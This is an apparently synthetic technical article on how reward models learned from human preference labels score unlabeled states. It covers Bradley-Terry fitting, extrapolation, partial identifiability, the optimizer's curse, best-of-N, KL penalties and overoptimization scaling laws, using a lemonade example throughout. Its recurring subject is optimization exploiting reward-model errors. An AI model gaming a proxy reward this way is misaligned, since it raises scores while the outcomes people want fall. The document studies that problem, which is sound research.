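# How linear, tree, neural, Gaussian-process and ensemble reward models score states that no one labeled

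## Preference labels and the states they leave out

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to something an AI system does or produces. Engineers fit it to human judgments and then train the system to score well on it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers use reward models when people can recognize good behavior but can't write a formula for it, as with a robot's backflip or a helpful answer to a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the roots of RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

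A state is whatever the reward model scores, which may be a robot's situation, one step of a trajectory, or a prompt together with a response. The true reward of a state is how much people want it. The reward model is trained to approximate this from preference labels. Each label records that a person preferred one of two examples to the other.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this up to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds on average. About an hour of human time was enough to teach novel behaviors such as a backflip. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The method was designed to save human time in this way, but it also meant that a fitted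 function supplied the reward for nearly everything the agent did, with no person checking.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a standard pipeline for language models. Developers first fine-tune the model on demonstrations, then fit a reward model to people's choices between responses, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Other rewards are now also used at that last stage. Alongside human feedback, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists rewards for answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code, and rewards from written rubrics that a language model applies.

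### From choices to scores

Fitting requires some assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance of being preferred, and that chance approaches 100% as the gap grows. When people compare clips or whole trajectories, r(A) is the sum of the rewards over the steps in A.

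The reward model is then whatever r makes the recorded choices most probable, or equivalently whatever r has the smallest loss:

loss(r) = − Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The sum has one term per label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) correctly describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. People don't follow the formula exactly, so Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that the labeler answered at random, however large the difference in reward.

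In its original setting, the Bradley-Terry model assigns each player in a tournament a number without using any features of the player. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so that each chatbot played over 26,000 matches on average. In reward modeling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, which gives N/2 labels for N responses, and a new response has appeared in none. To score a new response, the reward has to be a function of features that new and old responses share, such as the numbers a neural network uses to represent a text. Someone must therefore choose a family of candidate functions, called the model class. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) treats reward learning as a search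 within a chosen class, and uses decision trees where earlier work had used linear functions or deep networks.

With r in hand, an optimizer searches for high scores. An optimizer can be any search procedure, but in RLHF it usually adjusts a policy, the rule by which the agent or language model chooses what to do. In the version that Liu and colleagues give for language models, the policy maximizes

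average r − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of a reference policy, and τ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a policy that wanders far enough can raise its score through the reward model's errors while the true reward falls, which is called overoptimization.

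### Four glasses of lemonade

A machine makes lemonade with x spoons of sugar, where x can be any amount from 0 to 10. People compare glasses with 0, 1, 2 and 3 spoons but never taste anything sweeter. They prefer the sweeter glass 73% of the time when it has one more spoon, 88% when it has two more and 95% when it has three more. The inverse logistic function converts these frequencies to reward gaps of 1, 2 and 3, so each spoon adds 1 to the reward within the tasted range. The fit depends only on the gaps, so one reward value can be chosen freely. Setting r(0) = 0 gives r(1) = 1, r(2) = 2 and r(3) = 3.

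Two reward functions could describe how people really like their drink, where x is the number of spoons of sugar. In truth A, the reward is x up to three spoons and 6 − x after that, because the drink becomes sickly. In truth B, people always prefer more sugar, so the reward is x for any number of spoons.

| Spoons of sugar | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone taste it? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
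| Truth A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Truth B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

If the tasters compare all six possible pairs equally often, truth A and truth B both have an average loss of 0.445 per label, compared with 0.693 for coin-flipping. A function that matches both of them up to three spoons and then gives the fourth spoon a score of a million has the same loss.

The reason is that the loss contains r only at states that somebody compared, so changing r(10) does not affect it. Any two functions that agree on the compared states make the labels equally likely, however much they differ elsewhere. In Bayesian reasoning, equal likelihoods do not change the odds. Somebody who began by thinking truth A twice as probable as truth B should still think so after a million more tastings of the same four drinks.

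The difference matters once the machine chooses how many spoons to pour. If it optimizes for truth B, it pours ten spoons and earns −4 instead of 3 if truth A is correct. If it optimizes for truth A, it stops at three spoons and earns 3 instead of 10 if truth B is correct. Either mistake earns 7 less than the machine could have had. Nobody poured a ten-spoon glass for the taster, but a single comparison of one with a three-spoon glass would come close to settling which truth is correct, because the chance that the taster prefers the ten-spoon glass is 0.1% under truth A and 99.9% under truth B.

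### Gaps, and the region beyond the labels

The support of the preference data is the region of states that the data covers, here the four glasses. Every other glass is an unlabeled state, and any score a reward model gives it is an extrapolation. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) define extrapolation in much the same way for statistics in general, as inference about a function outside the support of the data, and say that it is impossible without added assumptions.

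This definition groups a glass with 1.5 spoons of sugar with a glass with 10, although the first lies between labeled states and the second lies beyond all of them. If one spoon of sugar never changes the reward by more than 2, the labeled glasses on either side of 1.5 spoons limit the reward there to between 1 and 2. At 10 spoons, the nearest label is seven spoons away and there is none on the far side, so the same assumption allows any reward from −11 to 17.

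With more than one feature, the usual boundary between interpolation and extrapolation is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the data. A new point counts as interpolation only if it falls inside the hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that in high dimensions almost no new points do. For points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, the number of samples needed to keep new points inside the hull grows like 2^(d/2)/d, which is about eleven trillion at 100 dimensions. They also tested ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, using 30 of the 512 features that a trained image network computes. Only about 1% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

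A language model with seven billion parameters typically represents a response as 4,096 numbers, so practically every new response a reward model scores will be outside the convex hull of the responses people compared. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to performance, because networks do well on test images that lie outside it. A text response can also be outside the hull and still closely resemble the labeled ones. The worrying cases are responses that differ from every labeled response in some way that people care about.

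### What unlimited comparisons would leave open

Even infinitely many labels can leave a reward only partially identifiable, meaning that several reward functions fit the data equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) precisely describes this ambiguity as a set of changes to the reward that no amount of data could detect.

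One such change is a mask, which lets the reward take any value on some set of transitions (a transition being a state, an action and the next state). If the labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model and compare every possible pair of trajectory fragments, of every length, infinitely often, their comparisons determine the reward everywhere except on a mask of impossible transitions. If they compare only complete trajectories from a starting state, the mask grows to cover all unreachable transitions, and the reward can also change by potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step, where γ is the discount on later rewards and Φ is any function of the state with the same value at all starting states. The intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are added up along a trajectory, so every total moves by the same constant and no preference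 changes.

If people have compared everything the agent could do, the labels leave the reward undetermined only in states the agent can never reach, which is harmless while the agent stays in the same environment. For any real dataset, though, the mask covers whatever people did not compare, and the optimizer can reach most of that. The lemonade machine, for example, can pour ten spoons, but the labels stop at three. Skalse and colleagues make a related point about rewards learned in one environment and used in another. If the reachable states differ greatly, the learned reward "will mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm", meaning its built-in preference for some functions over others.

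The lemonade labels show the size of each gap only because they are noisy. Tasters sometimes choose the less sweet glass, but do so less often as the gap widens. If they always chose the sweeter glass, the labels would show only the order of the glasses, and any increasing function would fit. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a gamble. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one earns either −10 or a prize, at even odds. The gamble is worth taking with a prize of 11 but not with a prize of 9. Both prizes put the three outcomes in the same order, so noiseless labels cannot distinguish the two cases.

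Even adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. It makes no difference in the lemonade example, where every choice is one glass. But Knox and colleagues consider an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, yet the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever and collect 1 point per step. Christiano's team dealt with the undetermined constant by rescaling their rewards to an average of zero. For language models, *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that when people compare only responses to the same prompt, rewards can shift by a different constant for each prompt without changing the comparisons. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only within prompts and argue for comparisons across prompts as well.

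All of this assumes that labelers behave as the model requires. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who attend to only part of what they compare and otherwise fall back on default choices. For any candidate reward, some pattern of defaults reproduces the labels, so the labels don't determine the reward even at the compared states. Neither a larger network nor more labels of the same kind helps. Richer labels can fix some problems of this sort. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds judgments of whether a single response meets a set standard. It proves that two such standards determine both the average reward of a response and how much opinions of it vary, but only on the support of the training data.

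### Choosing among the rewards that fit

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the rewards compatible with the data the feasible set. They observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and optimize it as if it were the true reward. They instead choose the action whose worst-case loss over the whole set is smallest. If truths A and B were the only candidates for the lemonade, this would mean pouring 6.5 spoons, which falls short of the best possible glass by 3.5 under either truth. But many other rewards also fit the labels, and with nothing to limit the reward beyond three spoons, the worst-case loss is unbounded. Even this method therefore needs an assumption from outside the labels to guarantee anything.

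Pfister and Bühlmann sort the available assumptions into three groups. The first is a formula that holds everywhere, such as a straight line. The second is a property that carries over from the support to the rest, such as smoothness, periodicity, or staying constant past the last data point. The third is a known mechanism, such as a law of physics. Their own proposal, which belongs to the second group, is that the function's slope outside the support stays within the range of slopes found inside it. If the reward climbs by a steady 1 per spoon between 0 and 3, this assumption forces it to keep climbing at that rate, so the method returns truth B with no margin of error, even if truth A is correct.

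*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee only for the trajectories in its data. The paper notes that if the true reward were linear in known features, a fairly small number of comparisons could in principle extend the guarantee to every trajectory, but that in practice one generally does not know whether the reward is linear.

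In ordinary reward modeling, people seldom deliberately choose an assumption about how to score unlabeled states. The assumption comes with the model class, which they may have picked for speed, accuracy or ease of interpretation. Past the third spoon, a linear model continues its slope to a score of 10, a tree repeats its last value of 3, a ReLU network eventually follows a straight line, and a standard Gaussian process gradually returns to its prior mean.

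## Why optimization moves into unlabeled states

The model classes disagree about glasses with more than three spoons of sugar, but this would hardly matter if the machine seldom poured that much. Suppose that, before optimization, its pours follow a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1 (a draw below zero counts as no sugar). Only 7% of glasses then hold more than three spoons. Suppose also that truth A is correct, so the drink gets worse after the third spoon. The linear reward model, which scores x spoons at x, still ranks two randomly drawn glasses correctly 98% of the time. It is wrong only when they hold more than six spoons in total.

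Now the machine draws 64 glasses and serves the one with the highest score. If testers compare two glasses served this way, the same reward model ranks them correctly less than once in a thousand comparisons, because nearly all glasses served this way lie past the peak.

*From Approximation to Emergence* calls this difference the reward-model generalization gap. It is the mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on the distribution that produced the comparisons and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's distribution. Engineers who test on held-out labels measure only the first. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured both for language models. They counted a response as unsupported if it contained a token that had zero probability, given the preceding text, under the distribution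 of the reward model's training data. They paired each response that a policy produced during reinforcement learning with the initial model's response to the same prompt, and had a stronger reward model judge each pair. The trained reward model agreed with the judge on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses, about the same as on its test set, but on only 58.10% of those with unsupported responses. The share of unsupported responses grew as reinforcement learning continued.

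Benchmark accuracy is a weak guide to policy quality for the same reason. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not reliably produce stronger language models. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Policy quality dropped sharply when the reward model's training prompts differed from the policy's, a clear case of distribution shift. It dropped even more when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, which is harder to explain by distribution shift alone.

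### The optimizer's curse

Selection would cause trouble even if a reward model's errors were random and averaged zero. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. Let option i have true value v(i) and an estimate s(i) that is right on average, and let w be the option with the highest estimate. Then

average of s(w) ≥ largest v(i) ≥ average of v(w)

The first inequality holds because the top estimate is never lower than the estimate for the truly best option. The second holds because no option is worth more than the best one. So whoever picks the option with the top estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even though each estimate is unbiased.

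If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. This expected disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They corrected a mistake in their simulation in 2007. When the true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

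*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for K candidates. The best-measured one overstates its true value, on average, by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ(K)

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured values, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ(K) is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. κ is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. More search therefore makes the overstatement worse, though at a slowing rate, and it does most damage when the candidates are really much alike.

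The formula assumes that every candidate's score is equally noisy. A reward model usually has much larger errors on unlabeled states, so picking the highest score tends to pick one of those states, even when the optimizer doesn't favor novelty. Suppose twenty glasses are all truly worth 3. Ten resemble labeled glasses, and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten resemble nothing in the data, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3. One of the unfamiliar glasses gets the top score more than 99% of the time, and that score overstates its value by 4.6 on average.

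Assuming that the errors are independent is still optimistic. The linear model overrates 5, 7 and 10 spoons because it extends the same slope too far, so scoring more sweet glasses will not average out the error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that when an evaluator's bias differs from option to option, the winner is selected partly for the bias in its score.

### Best-of-N lemonade

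Best-of-N, the simplest optimizer, draws N candidates and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Each pour has a 93.3% chance of staying at or below three spoons, so the chance that at least one of N pours exceeds three is 1 − 0.933^N. The linear model scores sweeter drinks higher, so the machine serves a glass with more than three spoons whenever the N pours include one.

| Glasses drawn (N) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 |
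|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that some glass exceeds 3 spoons | 7% | 24% | 67% | 99% | 100% |
| Average score of the served glass | 1.53 | 2.53 | 3.27 | 3.84 | 4.74 |
| Its average true reward under truth A | 1.47 | 2.31 | 2.53 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| KL from the original pours, in nats | 0 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 5.91 |

Under truth A, the true reward peaks at about a dozen draws, and by a thousand draws the customer would be better off with the first glass the machine poured. Under truth B, the score equals the true reward, so more draws always help.

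The last row uses a standard formula for how far best-of-N moves a policy:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Each possible draw has a rank u, the fraction of ordinary draws that score no higher. Taking the best of N multiplies the probability density at rank u by N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence of the winners from ordinary draws is the average logarithm of that factor over the winners, which is log N + (N − 1) × (the average of log u). For the highest of N uniform draws, log u averages −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

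Many papers had treated this as exact for language models. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice in N tries, as with long texts or with sugar measured on a continuous scale.

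The bound grows with log N, so a very large search looks like a small move in KL divergence. For sixty thousand draws, the bound is only 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-N does, unless the KL penalty holds it back. The best policy under that penalty has an exact form. Write r(y) for the score of a response y and define

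π*(y) = reference probability of y × e^(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective from the previous section, average r − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy), turns it into

τ log Z − τ × KL(policy ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when the policy equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the optimum. It reweights the reference policy's probability for each response exponentially by the response's score.

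The same exponential applies to errors in the reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that an error of Δr in the difference between two responses' rewards multiplies their relative odds by e^(Δr/τ). If τ is 0.1, overrating one response by a single point multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 22,000.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, conclude from this that a small prediction error under the reference distribution does not by itself control the value of the optimized policy. They study a small neural network that learns a reward depending on one hidden direction in the data. Lowering τ increases both the benefit from what the network has learned correctly and the harm from what it has learned badly, so only a certain range of τ is safe. In their analysis, this range shrinks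 when an imperfect proxy is used to set how much each example counts in the fitting.

For the lemonade machine the calculation is short. Multiplying a normal distribution by e^(x/τ) leaves its width alone and moves its mean up by 1/τ:

| τ | Average spoons | KL, in nats | Average true reward under truth A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.10 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 1.1 | 2.20 |
| 1/2 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.10 |
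| 1/5 | 6.5 | 12.5 | −0.50 |

If truth A is correct, the best setting of τ is 2/3, but under truth B any penalty only reduces the reward. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't depend on where the true reward starts to fall, and the engineer choosing τ may not know where that is.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The penalty has a second weakness, which depends on how often very large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the score into true value plus error and study the case where the error is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as t grows, the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) for every c > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed and normal distributions are not.

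Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and KL divergences arbitrarily close to zero. These policies very rarely produce responses whose scores are hugely inflated. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy that raises the frequency of scores above 1,000 to one in a hundred gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Gaining the same 10 points from scores above a million takes only one response in 100,000, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If scores were normally distributed, the first policy would have a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

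If the true value is light-tailed, it can hardly change when the policy has hardly moved, so the score rises sharply with almost no benefit to people. The formula for π* also fails in this case, because Z is infinite for every τ.

Loosening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit. This result can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true value is normal with standard deviation 1, and the score is perfectly accurate except when the true value lies between −1 and 1, where it has normal errors with standard deviation 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. But under extreme selection, practically all the selected options come from this middle band, so their true value cannot exceed 1,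 even though better options exist outside it.

The linear lemonade model fails in a similar way. Under truth A, its error is twice the number of spoons beyond three. This error is light-tailed when the pours are normally distributed, but it depends entirely on how sweet the drink is.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case real reward models fall into. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked approximately normal, but its scores for random token strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. Mixing the best one into 1% of the chat model's output would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original output and raised the average score by only about 0.02, so rare overrated strings were an inefficient way to raise the score. The search covered a tiny part of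 the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. If the result holds generally, heavy tails are probably not what has made language models overoptimize, and dependent errors are the likelier cause.

### The curves of 2022

Most of this work tries to explain measurements from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge the output at every stage of optimization would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the response it scored higher. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

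The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two curves fitted it:

best-of-N: R = d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they tested it at N up to 60,000.

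As proxy size increased, β decreased smoothly enough to predict. More data also helped, but less predictably, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It had the same effect as early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

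They also explain why the optimizer's curse cannot be the whole story. If a proxy equals the true reward plus independent normal noise, the expected true reward always rises with the proxy score, by a fraction

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

of each point. That fraction may be disappointing, but it is never negative, so noise of this kind cannot make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses leaving the proxy's training distribution. Their example is a proxy that has seen only cases where longer answers were better, and goes on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The lemonade machine does the same with sugar.

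The design is limited because the gold model and the proxies are related models, and because it does not measure any gap between the gold model's judgments and what people want.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, and the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

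Experiments also show patterns other than the rise and fall. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), on legal reasoning, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so stopping early would not have helped. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies whose task success kept rising while one kind of failure also became more common. An engineer watching only the overall success rate would have missed this. The paper uses the exponential reweighting in π* to predict which outcomes optimization will amplify.

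The main revision concerns data, where Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows like

√min(log M, K)

The proof treats the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL budget of K can then gain at most σ√(2K), even if it is optimized against the true rewards. The labels impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and because the rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other response, whose expected reward stays at μ. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt, and the maximum of those normal draws grows only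 like the square root of the logarithm of their number.

The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-N with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. With noiseless labels, however, the tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies.

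Either way, labels bring sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with log M, so ten times as many labels justify about 2.3 more nats of optimization.

The theory's independence assumption does not match the experiment. Under this assumption, a response that nobody compared has expected value μ, so choosing it offers no expected advantage. But when Aouad and colleagues evaluated their proxies on 128 prompts with no comparisons, optimization still improved the responses. The proxies must therefore have transferred information from the compared responses to the new ones. The theory represents this transfer with a single number, the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For a linear reward model, the transfer has an exact formula.

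## Linear reward models

A linear reward model describes each state by a list of numbers, called features, and scores the state by adding them up with weights:

r(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of d features, and fitting the model means choosing the d weights. So far the lemonade machine has had one feature, the number of spoons of sugar. In a language model, the features are usually the thousands of numbers that the network computes just before its last layer.

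The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on reward gaps. For label i the gap is w · xᵢ, where xᵢ is the preferred state's features minus the rejected state's features. Engineers often add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to keep the weights small. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the fitted weights, and with them the score of any state:

r(s) = (1/λ) Σ (1 − pᵢ) (xᵢ · φ(s))

where pᵢ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the choice in label i. Each label raises the score of every state whose features point the same way as xᵢ, and labels with a low pᵢ count for more. Nothing in the formula weakens with distance from the data. A state with twice the features of a labeled state gets twice its score.

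The labels determine how a linear reward model scores an unlabeled state if that state differs from the labeled states only in ways that states within compared pairs also differed. If it differs in a way that no compared pair did, its score depends on weights that the labels did not affect.

### More sugar, and the first spoon of salt

The lemonade fit is w = 1, because this slope reproduces the tasting frequencies exactly. The machine therefore gives ten spoons a score of 10 and pours them, which earns −4 under truth A and 10 under truth B. More tastings of the same four glasses would only narrow the estimate around 1. No slope would put a peak at three spoons, because a linear score is always highest at an edge of the range. With a positive slope, the optimizer chooses the most spoons the machine allows.

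Now suppose the machine can also add up to five spoons of salt, and that no glass anyone tasted contained any. The difference in salt is zero in every compared pair, so the likelihood does not depend on the weight for salt. All three rows of this table have the same loss of 0.445 per label:

| Weight on salt | 3 sugar, 0 salt | 10 sugar, 0 salt | 3 sugar, 1 salt | 10 sugar, 5 salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
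| 0 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| −4 | 3 | 10 | −1 | −10 |

Even a very light penalty on the weights selects the first row, which treats salt as harmless. Without a penalty, the gradient for salt is zero at every step of training, so the weight stays at its initial value. If that value were randomly set to 0.5, the machine would pour as much salt as it could.

Comparisons can determine a feature's weight only if the feature differs within some pairs. If tasters always compared two cold drinks or two warm ones, temperature would vary across the data, but its weight would still be undetermined.

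*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) measured a case like this with a simulated ground robot. A person steered the robot around a village, almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. Fitting terrain weights to this driving with a standard method gave 0.567 for asphalt, −0.304 for grass and exactly 0 for mud. The robot therefore preferred mud to grass, and on one test route it spent 90% of its time in mud. The cause was the same zero gradient, although the weights were learned from demonstrations rather than preference labels.

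The weights of features that vary together are harder to estimate from labels. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers a reward that mixes two qualities of a response, such as truthfulness and following instructions. A label helps to estimate the mixture only when the two qualities favor different responses. This happens in half of all pairs if the qualities are independent, but in only 14% if their correlation is 0.9, so the estimated weights become much more sensitive to outliers. If the correlation were perfect, the labels would determine only the sum of the two weights.

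### Better features do not supply the missing labels

People still choose linear rewards, partly because they can read the weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) also needs linearity for its geometry. Each answer from a person rules out the weight vectors on one side of a plane, leaving a polytope of those consistent with every answer. For nonlinear rewards, it cites Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 argument that designers can put the nonlinearity into the features.

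This helps little with the lemonade. If the engineer adds the square of the sugar as a second feature, the fit gives it a weight of 0, because the reward is a straight line between zero and three spoons. A better choice is h, the number of spoons beyond three. Truth A is then exactly x − 2h, so the model class contains it. But h was zero in every glass that people tasted, so, as with salt, the labels do not affect its weight. The penalty sets that weight to 0, and the machine pours ten spoons again.

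Choosing comparisons to suit the model class can hide the problem. For preferences without noise, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) computes the largest and smallest reward gap that the remaining weight vectors allow for a pair, and treats the pair as informative only if the two gaps have opposite signs. Under this sensible rule, a taster would be asked about salt. But if sugar is the only other feature, the taster would never be asked to compare ten spoons of sugar with three, even though that comparison would separate truth A from truth B. Every remaining weight vector gives sugar a positive weight, so they all score ten spoons higher.

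### How far an error can travel

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out what the labels do guarantee if the true reward is linear in known features. Their analysis uses the covariance matrix of the feature differences in n labels:

Σ_D = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

Let ŵ be the weights that maximize the likelihood and w* the true weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

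‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

where C is a constant and γ reflects how much a label can reveal (it shrinks as the possible reward gaps grow, because people then nearly always make the same choice). If Σ_D has no inverse, Zhu and colleagues add λI to it, and a matching term to the bound.

For an error vector e, the norm on the left is √(eᵀΣ_De), the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the pairs that people compared. The bound therefore limits error only on those pairs, on average. It does not limit error in the weight for salt, which contributes nothing to the norm.

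For a gap that nobody labeled, with feature difference u, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

error in the gap ≤ ‖ŵ − w*‖ × √(uᵀΣ_D⁻¹u)

The last factor measures how poorly the data cover the direction u. The factor is infinite for salt, which the lemonade data don't cover. With sugar alone, Σ_D is 3.33, and the factor for ten spoons against three is 7/√3.33, or 3.8. An error in the slope therefore makes the error in this reward gap 3.8 times as large as in a typical labeled gap. Since the bound shrinks like 1/√n, offsetting this takes about 15 times as many tastings.

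All of this assumes that the true reward is linear. Under truth A, the model scores ten spoons 7 higher than three, when their true reward is 7 lower. More labels do not reduce this error of 14. Zhu and colleagues also give a bound for nonlinear reward models, but it contains a term that does not vanish as n grows.

### Four actions and one unlucky label

Small average error on the labeled pairs is not enough for a good policy, even when the true reward is linear. Zhu and colleagues prove this with four actions and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9:

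| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 |
| a₂ | 1, 0, 0 | −1 |
| a₃ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 |

Of the n labels, n − 1 compare a₁ with a₂, which tests only the second weight. The remaining label compares a₂ with a₃ and is the only test of the first weight. The labeler chooses a₂, the less likely choice, with probability 27%. When this happens, the fitted first weight is normally positive because no other label offsets this one, and a₁ or a₂ gets the highest score. A greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated reward, then picks one of these and gets at least 1 less reward than a₄ would give.

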